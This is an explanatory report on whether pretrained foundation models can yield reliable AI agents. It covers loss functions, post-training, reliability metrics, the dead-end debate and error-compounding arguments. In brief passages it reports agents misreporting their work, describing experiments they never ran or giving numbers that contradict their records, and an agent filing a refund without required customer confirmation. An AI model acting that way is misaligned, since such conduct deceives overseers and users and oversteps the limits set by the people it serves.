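# Can pretraining on broad unlabelled data produce reliable AI agents?

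## What is a foundation model, and what would make an agent built on one reliable?

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data, such as text and images, and then adapt to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. An AI agent is such a model running in a loop. It takes an action, such as searching a database or issuing a refund, receives the result, and acts again until it completes the task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, points out that an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually does harm only once a person acts on it.

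More than a hundred researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021, in a long report called *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They applied it to any model that learns from broad data and that people can then adapt to a wide range of uses. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the same methods were spreading to images, speech and proteins, and "general-purpose model" because it obscured the model's unfinished state and need for adaptation. They did not mean to suggest that the foundation is sound, and wrote that they could not say "whether the foundation is trustworthy or not". Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, replied that the approach was not new, although the term was. The Stanford group had already acknowledged that neural networks that learn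 from unlabelled data go back decades. The scale had changed, as had the number of products built on the same few models.

That second change worried them because a defect in one model can turn up in every system built on it. In 2021 the warning mostly concerned software for processing language, but it now applies to agents too. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on models from three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so an outage or a safety regression in one family could affect many products at once. One advantage of this concentration is that evaluators have only a handful of models to study.

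### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it requires no human labelling. Software splits each document into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program scores this prediction against the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the actual token would have received a higher probability. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the correct answers come from the documents themselves.

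The usual score is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Please refund my water bottle", and treat each word as one token. After "Please refund my", the model might give "order" a probability of 0.30, "ticket" 0.10 and "water" only 0.02. The real word is "water", so the loss at that point is −ln(0.02), or about 3.91. After "water" the model gives "bottle" a probability of 0.50, for a loss of −ln(0.50), about 0.69. The average over the two words is 2.30. Had the model given "bottle" a probability of 0.90, the loss there would have fallen to about 0.11, and certainty in the right word would have brought it to zero. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the general formula is

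$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Training can't remove all of this loss, because a model can't tell from "Please refund my" what the customer bought. The best it can do is give each possible next word a probability that matches how often it follows such text.

Developers repeat this step over an enormous quantity of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Before training, developers filter the unlabelled data to remove duplicates, reduce harmful or private material and balance topics, so human choices still shape it. But the score does not measure whether a refund is due. A model lowers its loss by giving high probability to what people wrote, and people have written about refunds honestly, mistakenly and in fiction.

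### From base model to refund agent

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. A shop could not use one to answer customers. Given a customer's message about a leaking water bottle, it may write a helpful reply, a second complaint, or the rest of a web forum page, since all of these follow such messages somewhere in its training data.

So developers train it further, usually calling this stage post-training. Here, "later training" means everything that comes after pretraining. One method is imitation. Developers collect examples of good conduct, such as conversations in which a support worker looks up the order, asks the customer to confirm and then issues the refund, and train the model to predict the worker's side. Another method uses preferences. People, or another AI model, compare two replies, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer.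 In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score (perhaps 1 if the right order ends up refunded and 0 otherwise), and training adjusts it to score higher next time. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the developers of a recent open model, describes this stage as eliciting, refining and also adding capabilities.

The border between pretraining and later training has blurred. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, report that pretraining data usually contain almost no records of agents at work. Their team at the chip company NVIDIA therefore added "midtraining", a stage of hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly software-engineering records with a small share of recorded agent sessions. The model still learns by predicting tokens, as in pretraining, but this report counts midtraining as later training because its data were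 assembled with agents in mind. Singhal and colleagues also found that scores taken before the final stages, including a version of the log loss, did not reliably predict how well a model would do as an agent afterwards. That result comes from coding agents built on one family of models, so it is limited evidence on its own.

Different companies may carry out the different stages. For its coding model Composer 2, the software company Cursor began with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor then added more prediction training on data that was mostly code, a short phase of imitation, and reinforcement learning on agent tasks. A company can therefore sell an agent without pretraining a model from scratch or choosing what the original model learned from.

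After all this training, the model still only produces tokens. A scaffold turns it into an agent: software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) breaks each turn of the loop into five steps, which a refund case from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) can illustrate. *τ-bench* tests agents by having them serve simulated customers of an invented shop. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

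1. The scaffold passes the customer's message to the model.
2. It adds stored material that bears on the case, such as the shop's written policy and the conversation so far.
3. The model writes a proposed action, for instance a request to look up the order.
4. The scaffold checks the proposal, at the least for whether it has the right form.
5. If the proposal passes, the scaffold carries it out on the shop's database, and the result becomes part of what the model sees on the next turn.

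After some rounds of this, the agent should have worked out that shop policy allows either a return or an exchange on a delivered order, but not both. It should also have worked out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so it should return the bottle. It then writes the command that files the return.

Ordinary code enforces some of the shop's rules, but others depend on how the model behaves. If the agent names a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. The policy document also requires the customer to explicitly confirm a return, but the agent can file the return without asking. Yao and colleagues admit that their grading, which mainly compares the final database with the correct one, could pass an agent that did so. Because payments are hard to undo, Xu recommends further checks or a person's approval before an agent makes one.

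### Succeeding often and being reliable

Two refund agents might each receive 1,000 requests a day and get 900 right. The first fails on all 100 requests for purchases made with a gift card, and on nothing else. The second fails on 100 requests that follow no pattern. Their success rates are identical, but once the shop notices the gift card problem, it can send those requests to its staff and leave the rest to the first agent. The staff would have to check all 1,000 requests to catch the second agent's errors.

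The difference between the two agents shows when each handles every request 20 times. The first succeeds on all 20 tries for 90% of the requests and fails on all 20 for the rest. If the second has a 90% chance on each try, independently of the others, it succeeds on all 20 for only about 12% of requests (0.9^20). Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. The older pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, suits work such as programming, where a test can pick out the good attempt. The second agent would score higher than the first on pass@20, at nearly 100% against 90%, but that is little use to a customer who asks for a refund once, because the agent gets only one attempt.

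Real agents fall somewhere between these two. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds and changes to orders. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model, succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and on all 20 attempts for 47.5% of the tasks. If its failures had been spread evenly and at random across the tasks, it would have succeeded all 20 times on almost none of them, so much of its success was repeatable. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts, but on all 20 attempts for only 10.9% of the tasks. It failed every time on roughly another 11%, and its results varied between attempts on the remaining tasks, nearly four in five.

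In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish average success from reliability. They argue that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable in an assistant but not in an agent that works unattended. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. On this account, a reliable agent behaves consistently under varied conditions, its failures are foreseeable, and their severity is limited, which is what they mean by safety.

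Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, count accuracy as part of reliability, along with consistency and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Rabanser and colleagues treat accuracy separately, which makes it easier to see when a model has improved on one but not the other. Both still matter, because an agent that refused every refund would be perfectly consistent but useless to a shop.

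Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) approach reliability from the engineering of machines in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue that calling a system reliable means little without specifying what counts as a failure, the conditions under which the claim holds, and the evidence for it. Many claims about AI don't meet this standard. For the refund agent, failures would have to include paying the right sum without the customer's confirmation. The conditions would include the shop's policy, its tools and the kinds of customer it serves.

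### Track records, bounds and proofs

Evidence that an agent is reliable can vary greatly in strength. A track record might show that the agent handled 10,000 refunds last month and got 12 wrong. By itself, that doesn't guarantee anything about next month, and Pan and colleagues stress that such evidence can stop being valid when anyone changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

A statistical bound goes further by adding assumptions. Suppose the shop draws 3,000 requests at random, checks them all and finds no failures. If the agent's true failure rate were one in 1,000 or higher, a sample with no failures would occur at most about 5% of the time. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, as long as future requests resemble the sampled ones and the agent stays the same. The shop can't tell from the bound which request will fail, or how badly.

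A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. If the refund tool's code is written to reject any refund larger than the price paid, the code works, and the recorded price is correct, nothing the model writes can make that tool issue a larger refund. This limits only the size of the refund, so the agent can still refund the wrong customer. Bounds and proofs are both guarantees, meaning that a statement about behaviour follows from stated assumptions. A track record becomes a guarantee only when someone supplies such assumptions.

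### Two questions and two kinds of training

People who argue over whether pretraining "works" are often asking different questions. One is about capability, and asks whether models that begin by predicting text lead to general intelligence, meaning competence across the full range of human intellectual work, or run into a limit. The other is about assurance, and asks what a model's pretraining justifies us in expecting from an agent built on it. Answering one doesn't settle the other because, as Rabanser and colleagues observe, a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a modest one can be very reliable within its limits. A model that proves hard theorems might still occasionally refund the wrong order, while a pocket calculator is an extreme example of a modest but reliable system.

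The claim that pretraining can produce reliable agents could also mean either that prediction on broad data is enough on its own or that it is a good first stage for later training. Every agent in commercial use has a model that went through later training and runs inside a scaffold. Base models do so poorly as agents that agent tests give unreliable results on them, so Singhal and colleagues evaluated their own only after further training. A refund agent's record therefore reflects pretraining, later training and the scaffold together. Attributing any part of that record to pretraining requires an experiment that changes one stage and holds the others fixed.

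## Are large pretrained models a path to general intelligence or a dead end?

Yann LeCun is the best-known researcher to call large language models a dead end. In 2025, he said that they are useful tools but won't reach human-level intelligence, because they lack an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning (Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*). LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He left in November 2025 and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, a start-up that builds a different kind of system (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

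### How much has a four-year-old seen?

LeCun's favourite argument is a piece of arithmetic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), reported the latest version in November. A typical large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes a token that makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

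$$16{,}000 \text{ hours} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 2 \text{ MB per second} \approx 115 \text{ TB}$$

So the child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models take in from the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The multiplication is right, but the inputs have changed a lot. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun put the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second and the text at 20 terabytes, which left the child ahead by about 50 to 1. His current figures put the two level, but his conclusion is the same. Other estimates for the nerve run from about 1 to 10 megabits a second, or 7 to 72 terabytes over the four years. If the conclusion holds at all of these ratios, it must depend on the kind of data rather than the amount. The premise that matters is that seeing and handling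 things teaches physics and causation, and that reading about them doesn't teach enough of either.

The number of bytes in data is a poor measure of how much can be learned from it. At LeCun's rate, a child who stares at a bedroom ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, nearly all of it repeated from one second to the next. The same number of bytes of English text would fill more than 10,000 long novels. Fridman raised a version of this objection in 2024, suggesting that language is already highly compressed and might contain enough information to build a model of the world. LeCun replied that language only approximates the mental models people think with, and that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though a simulated one might be enough. Repetition also has some value, since a network that learns by prediction can only learn from the predictable parts of its data.

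A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* pointed out that a chart comparing models with sighted people should also include blind and deafblind people. A child blind from birth receives none of the 115 terabytes of visual data and can still become a mathematician. This refutes the argument from visual data, but it weakens the claim about grounding less, because a blind child still interacts physically with objects.

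The same commenter also argued that a fair comparison has to include the images that frontier models train on. Developers now use images and video as well as text, so a conclusion about text alone no longer applies to the systems in dispute. In 2024, LeCun dismissed such additions as hacks, because developers train a vision system separately, convert each picture into something resembling tokens, and feed the results to the language model. He argued that the model still never learns how objects move. He blames the training method for this and wants to replace it.

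### Predicting the gist of a scene

A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody can do the same for every possible video frame, because even a frame of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey has 256^10,000 possible versions. LeCun gives the example of a camera panning across a room. A good model might predict that a wall and a lamp will come into view, but it can't predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet, and a training score that counts every pixel penalizes it for missing those details. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to learn useful features by reconstructing missing parts of images and video, and that it had been a complete failure.

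His replacement is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It also learns by prediction, but it predicts a summary of the missing material.

1. Software takes a video clip, x, and makes a damaged copy, x̃, with some regions hidden.
2. An encoder, f, turns each of the two into a representation, which is a list of numbers. (The two encoders are usually the same network, or nearly so.)
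3. A predictor, g, tries to work out the representation of the full clip from that of the damaged one.
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the prediction and the target:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert\, g(f(\tilde{x})) - f(x) \,\rVert$$

The encoder can leave out the carpet because a good score doesn't require it. The same freedom lets the encoder produce the same numbers for every clip, which would make prediction trivial and bring the loss to zero without the encoder learning anything. Developers have to prevent this collapse. An early method, contrastive learning, pushes the representations of different inputs apart.

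To build an agent, LeCun adds actions. His world model takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. An agent can use it to compare several actions and pick the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. In a lecture at Brown, LeCun complained that almost none of today's agents can predict what their actions will do, and that this might make them dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A refund agent with a world model would predict the state of the order and the customer's balance after a return, and after an exchange, before filing either. Researchers disagree about whether language models already do something like this internally, which is an empirical question.

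The best evidence for JEPA so far is V-JEPA 2, which Meta published in June 2025. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the opening of the paper's abstract, which describes combining internet-scale video with a small amount of robot data. The video came to more than a million hours and the robot recordings to less than 62. The researchers then gave the system a picture of the desired result. It predicted the representation that each of several candidate sequences of arm movements would lead to, made the first move of the best one, and planned again. This worked on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The newsletter Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot learned to move specific objects on command without having seen them before. Meta reported a success rate of 65% to 80% at picking up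 and placing unfamiliar objects. That's a real result from very little robot data, but the tasks are short and much simpler than clearing a table.

Researchers have continued to develop the pixel-predicting approach that LeCun had dismissed. According to the same newsletter, generative world models already produce photorealistic scenes and help to train self-driving cars, and Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 to build very large ones.

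V-JEPA 2's first stage is pretraining on broad unlabelled data, though this is often overlooked in the debate. LeCun objects to predicting text and to predicting every detail, but he firmly believes that a system should first learn by predicting large amounts of unlabelled data.

### Sutton, Sutskever and Marcus

Richard Sutton's objection would apply to video as much as to text. He worked out much of the mathematics of reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto in the 1980s. People often quote his essay *The Bitter Lesson* in favour of scaling because it says that general methods with a lot of computation beat attempts to build in human knowledge. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models don't follow the lesson as well as people think. He argued that a model that imitates text learns what a person would say next, not what would happen next,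 and has no goal that would make one outcome better than another. For instance, a model trained on support transcripts learns that workers write "your refund is on its way", whether or not the money arrived.

Patel replied that imitation might still give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, saying that without a goal no action is right or wrong, so imitation gives the model no knowledge to start from. Practice so far supports Patel. Developers take models that learned by imitation, train them further on scored tasks, and get large improvements, which would be hard to explain if imitation had taught the models nothing useful. But the scores stop when training stops, so these models still differ from Sutton's picture of intelligence, in which a system keeps learning from the results of its actions for as long as it acts.

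Ilya Sutskever is a more awkward critic for defenders of scaling because he helped start it. He co-founded OpenAI, and his 2012 image-recognition network, AlexNet, convinced much of the field that large networks worked. He divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and Transformer quotes him as saying that the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In November 2025 he told Patel that this is because models generalise far worse than people do. He compared a model to a student who becomes superb at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours. In his example, a second student practises for 100 hours and does well enough, but has the better career because what that student learned carries over to other work.

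Models have since proved theorems nobody had proved before, and those proofs can't have been in the training data. This only partly answers Sutskever, because the first student also solves new problems, as long as they come from the field he practised in. Sutskever's doubt is about performance outside that field. He hasn't said publicly what would fix the problem, which makes his diagnosis difficult to test.

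Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for more than a decade that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI (programs that manipulate explicit rules and symbols), explains the recent gains differently. He wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026 in response to a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The chart shows the length of software task that a model can complete, measured in human working time, which had reached about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus's first main objection is that the chart counts a task length as within reach at a 50% success rate, which he regards as no evidence of reliability. His second is that much of the improvement, he thinks, probably came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and verification programs, and not from larger models.

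He is right about the 50%, and the point stands however capable models become. The claim about tools is harder to judge, because a chart of results over time can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. Someone would have to hold the tools fixed and change the model, then do the reverse. The mathematics of late 2026 gives him some support, since a program checked every step of the most famous AI proof. But a proof checker can only accept or reject steps that something else came up with, and the same checker had been available to mathematicians for years.

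### The defenders

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, took the other side in a public debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder. He compared next-token prediction to evolution. Natural selection also follows a simple rule, favouring organisms that leave more offspring, and at sufficient scale it produced eyes and brains, so a simple training objective need not produce a simple system. As evidence, he pointed out that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers who examine the networks find internal pathways for arithmetic that no programmer put there. He saw no sign of the returns running out.

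LeCun answered that a child learns about gravity and the permanence of objects in a few months, yet there is still no robot that can clear the dinner table. Both had a point, but Brown's evidence concerned work with symbols, while LeCun's concerned physical objects. Brown's evidence has since become much stronger. LeCun has conceded some of Brown's case, though he describes this as no loss. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he grants language models are superhuman at translation and some coding, but insists that no path leads from them to human-level intelligence.

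The leaders of the AI companies mostly defend the present path by predicting when it will succeed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. His co-founder Shane Legg provisionally estimates a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November. Hassabis and Legg are predicting different things. Hassabis means the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed a test in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to derive general relativity. Legg's minimal version requires the cognitive tasks that an ordinary person can typically do. LeCun, for comparison, said in April 2026 that at the very best the field might be convinced within five years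 that it was on a good path.

These forecasts aren't arguments, and they come from people with a commercial interest in the outcome. They also don't amount to a defence of pretraining alone. Hassabis has said that scaling will be at least a key part of general intelligence and might be all of it, but that one or two further breakthroughs may be necessary. His position is therefore closer to Sutskever's than the word "defender" suggests.

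The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) makes a different argument against Amodei's vision, using the example of the atomic bomb. Los Alamos, where the geniuses were, accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, and most of the rest went on factories for uranium and plutonium. That is a good reason to doubt that intelligence quickly turns into cures or power, but it doesn't bear on whether the machines will be intelligent.

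### Work that a program can check

According to the same column, AI has done best where data are plentiful, feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) build a third position around a similar idea. They describe AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to adapt much more slowly. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to verify and what it can do when it isn't.

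This has a plausible explanation. In reinforcement learning, a program can score code by running it, or a formal proof by checking it, millions of times using little compute, but no program can judge as reliably whether a research question was worth asking.

Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), from their own evaluation project, CRUX. The researchers gave each of two agents the central question of an unpublished machine learning paper, then asked that paper's authors to review the agent's work. The agents had six days, internet access and a $3,000 budget for running the model. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents did all of the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but failed at deciding what to do. According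 to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them on the basis of poor data. When their own automatic reviews found faults, they added caveats. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and neither spent half of its budget.

Two papers is a very small sample. The researchers acknowledge that the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The models, mainly Claude Opus 4.8, were no longer the best available by the end of 2026. But two other groups found much the same. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine frontier agents write 15 follow-up papers each, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing. Scientists at US national laboratories set conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet, and none of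 the 135 papers met them all. An integrity check failed 114 of the papers, most often because the agent described work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains.

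So the gap is real, at least for the models of mid-2026, but a single round of tests can't show whether it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues say they will repeat their tests with better models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, claims to see a trend, based on companies' data about their own use of AI. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, would overturn his general outlook.

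### What people expected, and what happened

Sceptics have been most wrong about mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Those problems have known answers, but that same month OpenAI announced that its models had solved an open one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 88 hours. It concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten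 it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Hardly anyone predicted this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium kind was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

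| What Todd checked | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that agents complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

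Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events, were among the least accurate, as was the general public. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress. AI company leaders came closest but were too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

Not all forecasters underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a different survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The result was 40.7%. The group underestimated progress on a hacking benchmark by 20 points but did well overall. Accuracy depended on who was asked and how far ahead they had to forecast.

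LeCun's version of the dead-end view in 2024 was that language models can't really reason, certainly can't plan, and retrieve their answers without thinking. In 2025 he added that they use a fixed amount of computation on every response, but by then developers were already training models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so that harder problems got more computation. 凤凰网's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he attributed the successes in programming and mathematics to the predictable sequences in those fields. That explanation fits poorly with a proof that people had failed to find for 167 years. The claim that such systems can only retrieve is wrong, and it's fair to be less confident in other firm claims about what they will never do. But most of what forecasters scored was work with checkable answers (revenue is the main exception), so the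 results provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

### Robots, small data and frozen weights

LeCun's best evidence still comes from the physical world. In the same October speech, given in Seoul, he said that no robot does a task it hasn't been trained for. He also said there are no Level 5 self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person could in any conditions, whereas a teenager learns to drive in a matter of hours.

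Teenagers learn to drive with far less practice than self-driving cars. Florida requires fifty hours of supervised practice, which comes to perhaps 1,500 miles. The cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, have driven more than 200 million miles, as Transformer notes, plus billions in simulation, and one still occasionally drives in circles. But the teenager starts with 16 years of seeing and moving, and with whatever evolution supplied before that. Kapoor and colleagues also describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. A system can need 100,000 times the practice and still become more reliable than the teenager within the area it serves, so efficient learning and dependable behaviour are different things.

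The division between the two camps is less clear in household robotics than LeCun suggests. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it sometimes failed. Its model, π0.5, started from a pretrained model of images and language. This approach and JEPA have each produced robots that can cope with something new, but neither has produced one that a family could trust to do the dishes unsupervised.

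Children also learn language from far fewer words than models do. Frank (2023) estimates that the people around a child produce at most about a million words a month, or 200 million by the age of 20. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has read roughly 100,000 times as much. This is the reverse of LeCun's calculation, and probably the better argument, because it compares language with language. Defenders of pretraining can answer that a model only has to do this reading once. Since GPT-3 in 2020, pretrained models have been able to pick up many new tasks from a few examples in their instructions, which looks much more like the way a person learns. But they do this best when the task resembles something they have already read, which brings the argument back to Sutskever's two students.

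The model doesn't retain what it picks up this way. Developers freeze its weights before release, so an agent that mishandles a gift-card refund on Monday will do the same on Tuesday unless the scaffold has stored a note about the mistake or someone has retrained the model. Notes help, but the model has to find, read and apply them each time. Some companies retrain often. Cursor said in September 2025 that it updated its code-completion model several times a day, based on which suggestions users accepted. This is learning from consequences after deployment, in roughly Sutton's sense, although engineers control the process, run it in batches and use a very simple signal of success.

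### Three claims under one name

"Dead end" has meant at least three things. The most modest is that predicting more and more text will never produce general intelligence by itself. LeCun's arithmetic supports at most this claim, and Marcus says that his well-known essay about deep learning "hitting a wall" was about pure scaling. The claim is probably true, and the leading laboratories act as though it is, since all of them add reinforcement learning, tools and images. Pretraining may still be improving even so. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures, which Zvi mentions, on how the perplexity of its pretrained models (e raised to the power of the log loss) has improved over time. It is less certain how much this improvement helps agents, since Singhal and colleagues found such scores a poor guide to how coding agents turn out.

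Some people also call language models a dead end even with reinforcement learning, long reasoning, tools and a scaffold added. The proofs of 2026 refuted the claim that such systems can't reason their way to anything new. Whether they will ever match people across the full range of intellectual work is still an open question. The best evidence that they won't is their failures at open-ended research, and robots and frozen weights provide further evidence. But all of this evidence describes what models couldn't do at a given date, and evidence of that kind has quickly become outdated in the past two years. Rerunning the CRUX tests on each new generation of models would be more informative than further argument about what prediction can do in principle.

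The boldest version of this criticism, which has the least support, blames the transformer. This network design, invented in 2017 and used in every major language model since, can draw directly on any earlier token when processing each one. Sutton's complaint is about goals and Sutskever's is about generalisation, and either problem could come from the training rather than the network. Even V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers. To show that the design was at fault, someone would have to train a different one on the same data, with the same computation, and find that it learned things the transformer couldn't. None of these critics bases his argument on such a comparison.

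## Does predicting the next word well guarantee acting well?

LeCun also has an argument about reliability, and it takes only one line of mathematics. A language model is autoregressive, meaning that it writes one token at a time and bases each on the ones before. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, with no way back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

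$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an answer has about an even chance of reaching 70 tokens without an error (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49) and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of reaching 1,000. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) concluded that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

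A refund case can easily run to 2,000 tokens once the agent has looked up the orders and written to the customer. Even at an error rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives the agent only a 14% chance of handling it correctly. The strongest agent that Li and colleagues tested succeeded on two-thirds of its business tasks. Either its error rate is far lower than one in 1,000, or the formula doesn't describe its behaviour.

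### Constant, independent and permanent errors

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions. The formula assumes that every token has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from an error. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that independence is "a very strong assumption", and LeCun (2025) added this assumption to the slide. The slides for the Brown lecture, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), omit the formula.

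Tokens don't all carry the same risk. In "Your refund of $54.04 is on its way", nearly all the risk lies in the amount and in whether the agent really issued the refund. If a case of 2,000 tokens contains ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are safe, the agent completes the case without an error about 90% of the time.

Errors also cluster in certain kinds of request. If gift card requests make up 10% of the shop's cases, and its agent fails on all of them and on nothing else, it will complete 90% of its cases however long they are. Averaging its errors over all its tokens and putting the result into the formula would wrongly predict that its completion rate falls steadily as cases get longer.

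Recovery makes the largest difference. Miranda's alternative model has two states, on track and off track. At each step the system slips off with probability e and gets back on with probability r. Over a long run, it is on track for this share of the time:

$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

If e is 1% and r is 10%, the share is about 91%, whether the run lasts 70 steps or 70,000. Miranda proposes testing which model better fits data on success at different lengths. He expects the answer to depend on whether the system has a checker, such as the proof language Lean, that rejects a bad step so the model can try another. He hasn't reported results, but mathematical work from 2026 suggests an answer for proofs. The shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Zvi described has 76,000 lines. At ten tokens a line, a model that couldn't correct its errors would need an error rate below one in a million per token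 to have an even chance of writing it. It's much more plausible that the system made many errors and corrected them.

A refund agent can't always correct its mistakes. If it types an order number that doesn't exist, the tool returns an error and the agent can look the number up again. If it types another customer's valid order number, the money may be gone. LeCun's formula describes irreversible actions like this reasonably well if n is the number of such actions rather than the number of tokens. A case of 2,000 tokens might include one or two.

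### How small slips lead to unfamiliar situations

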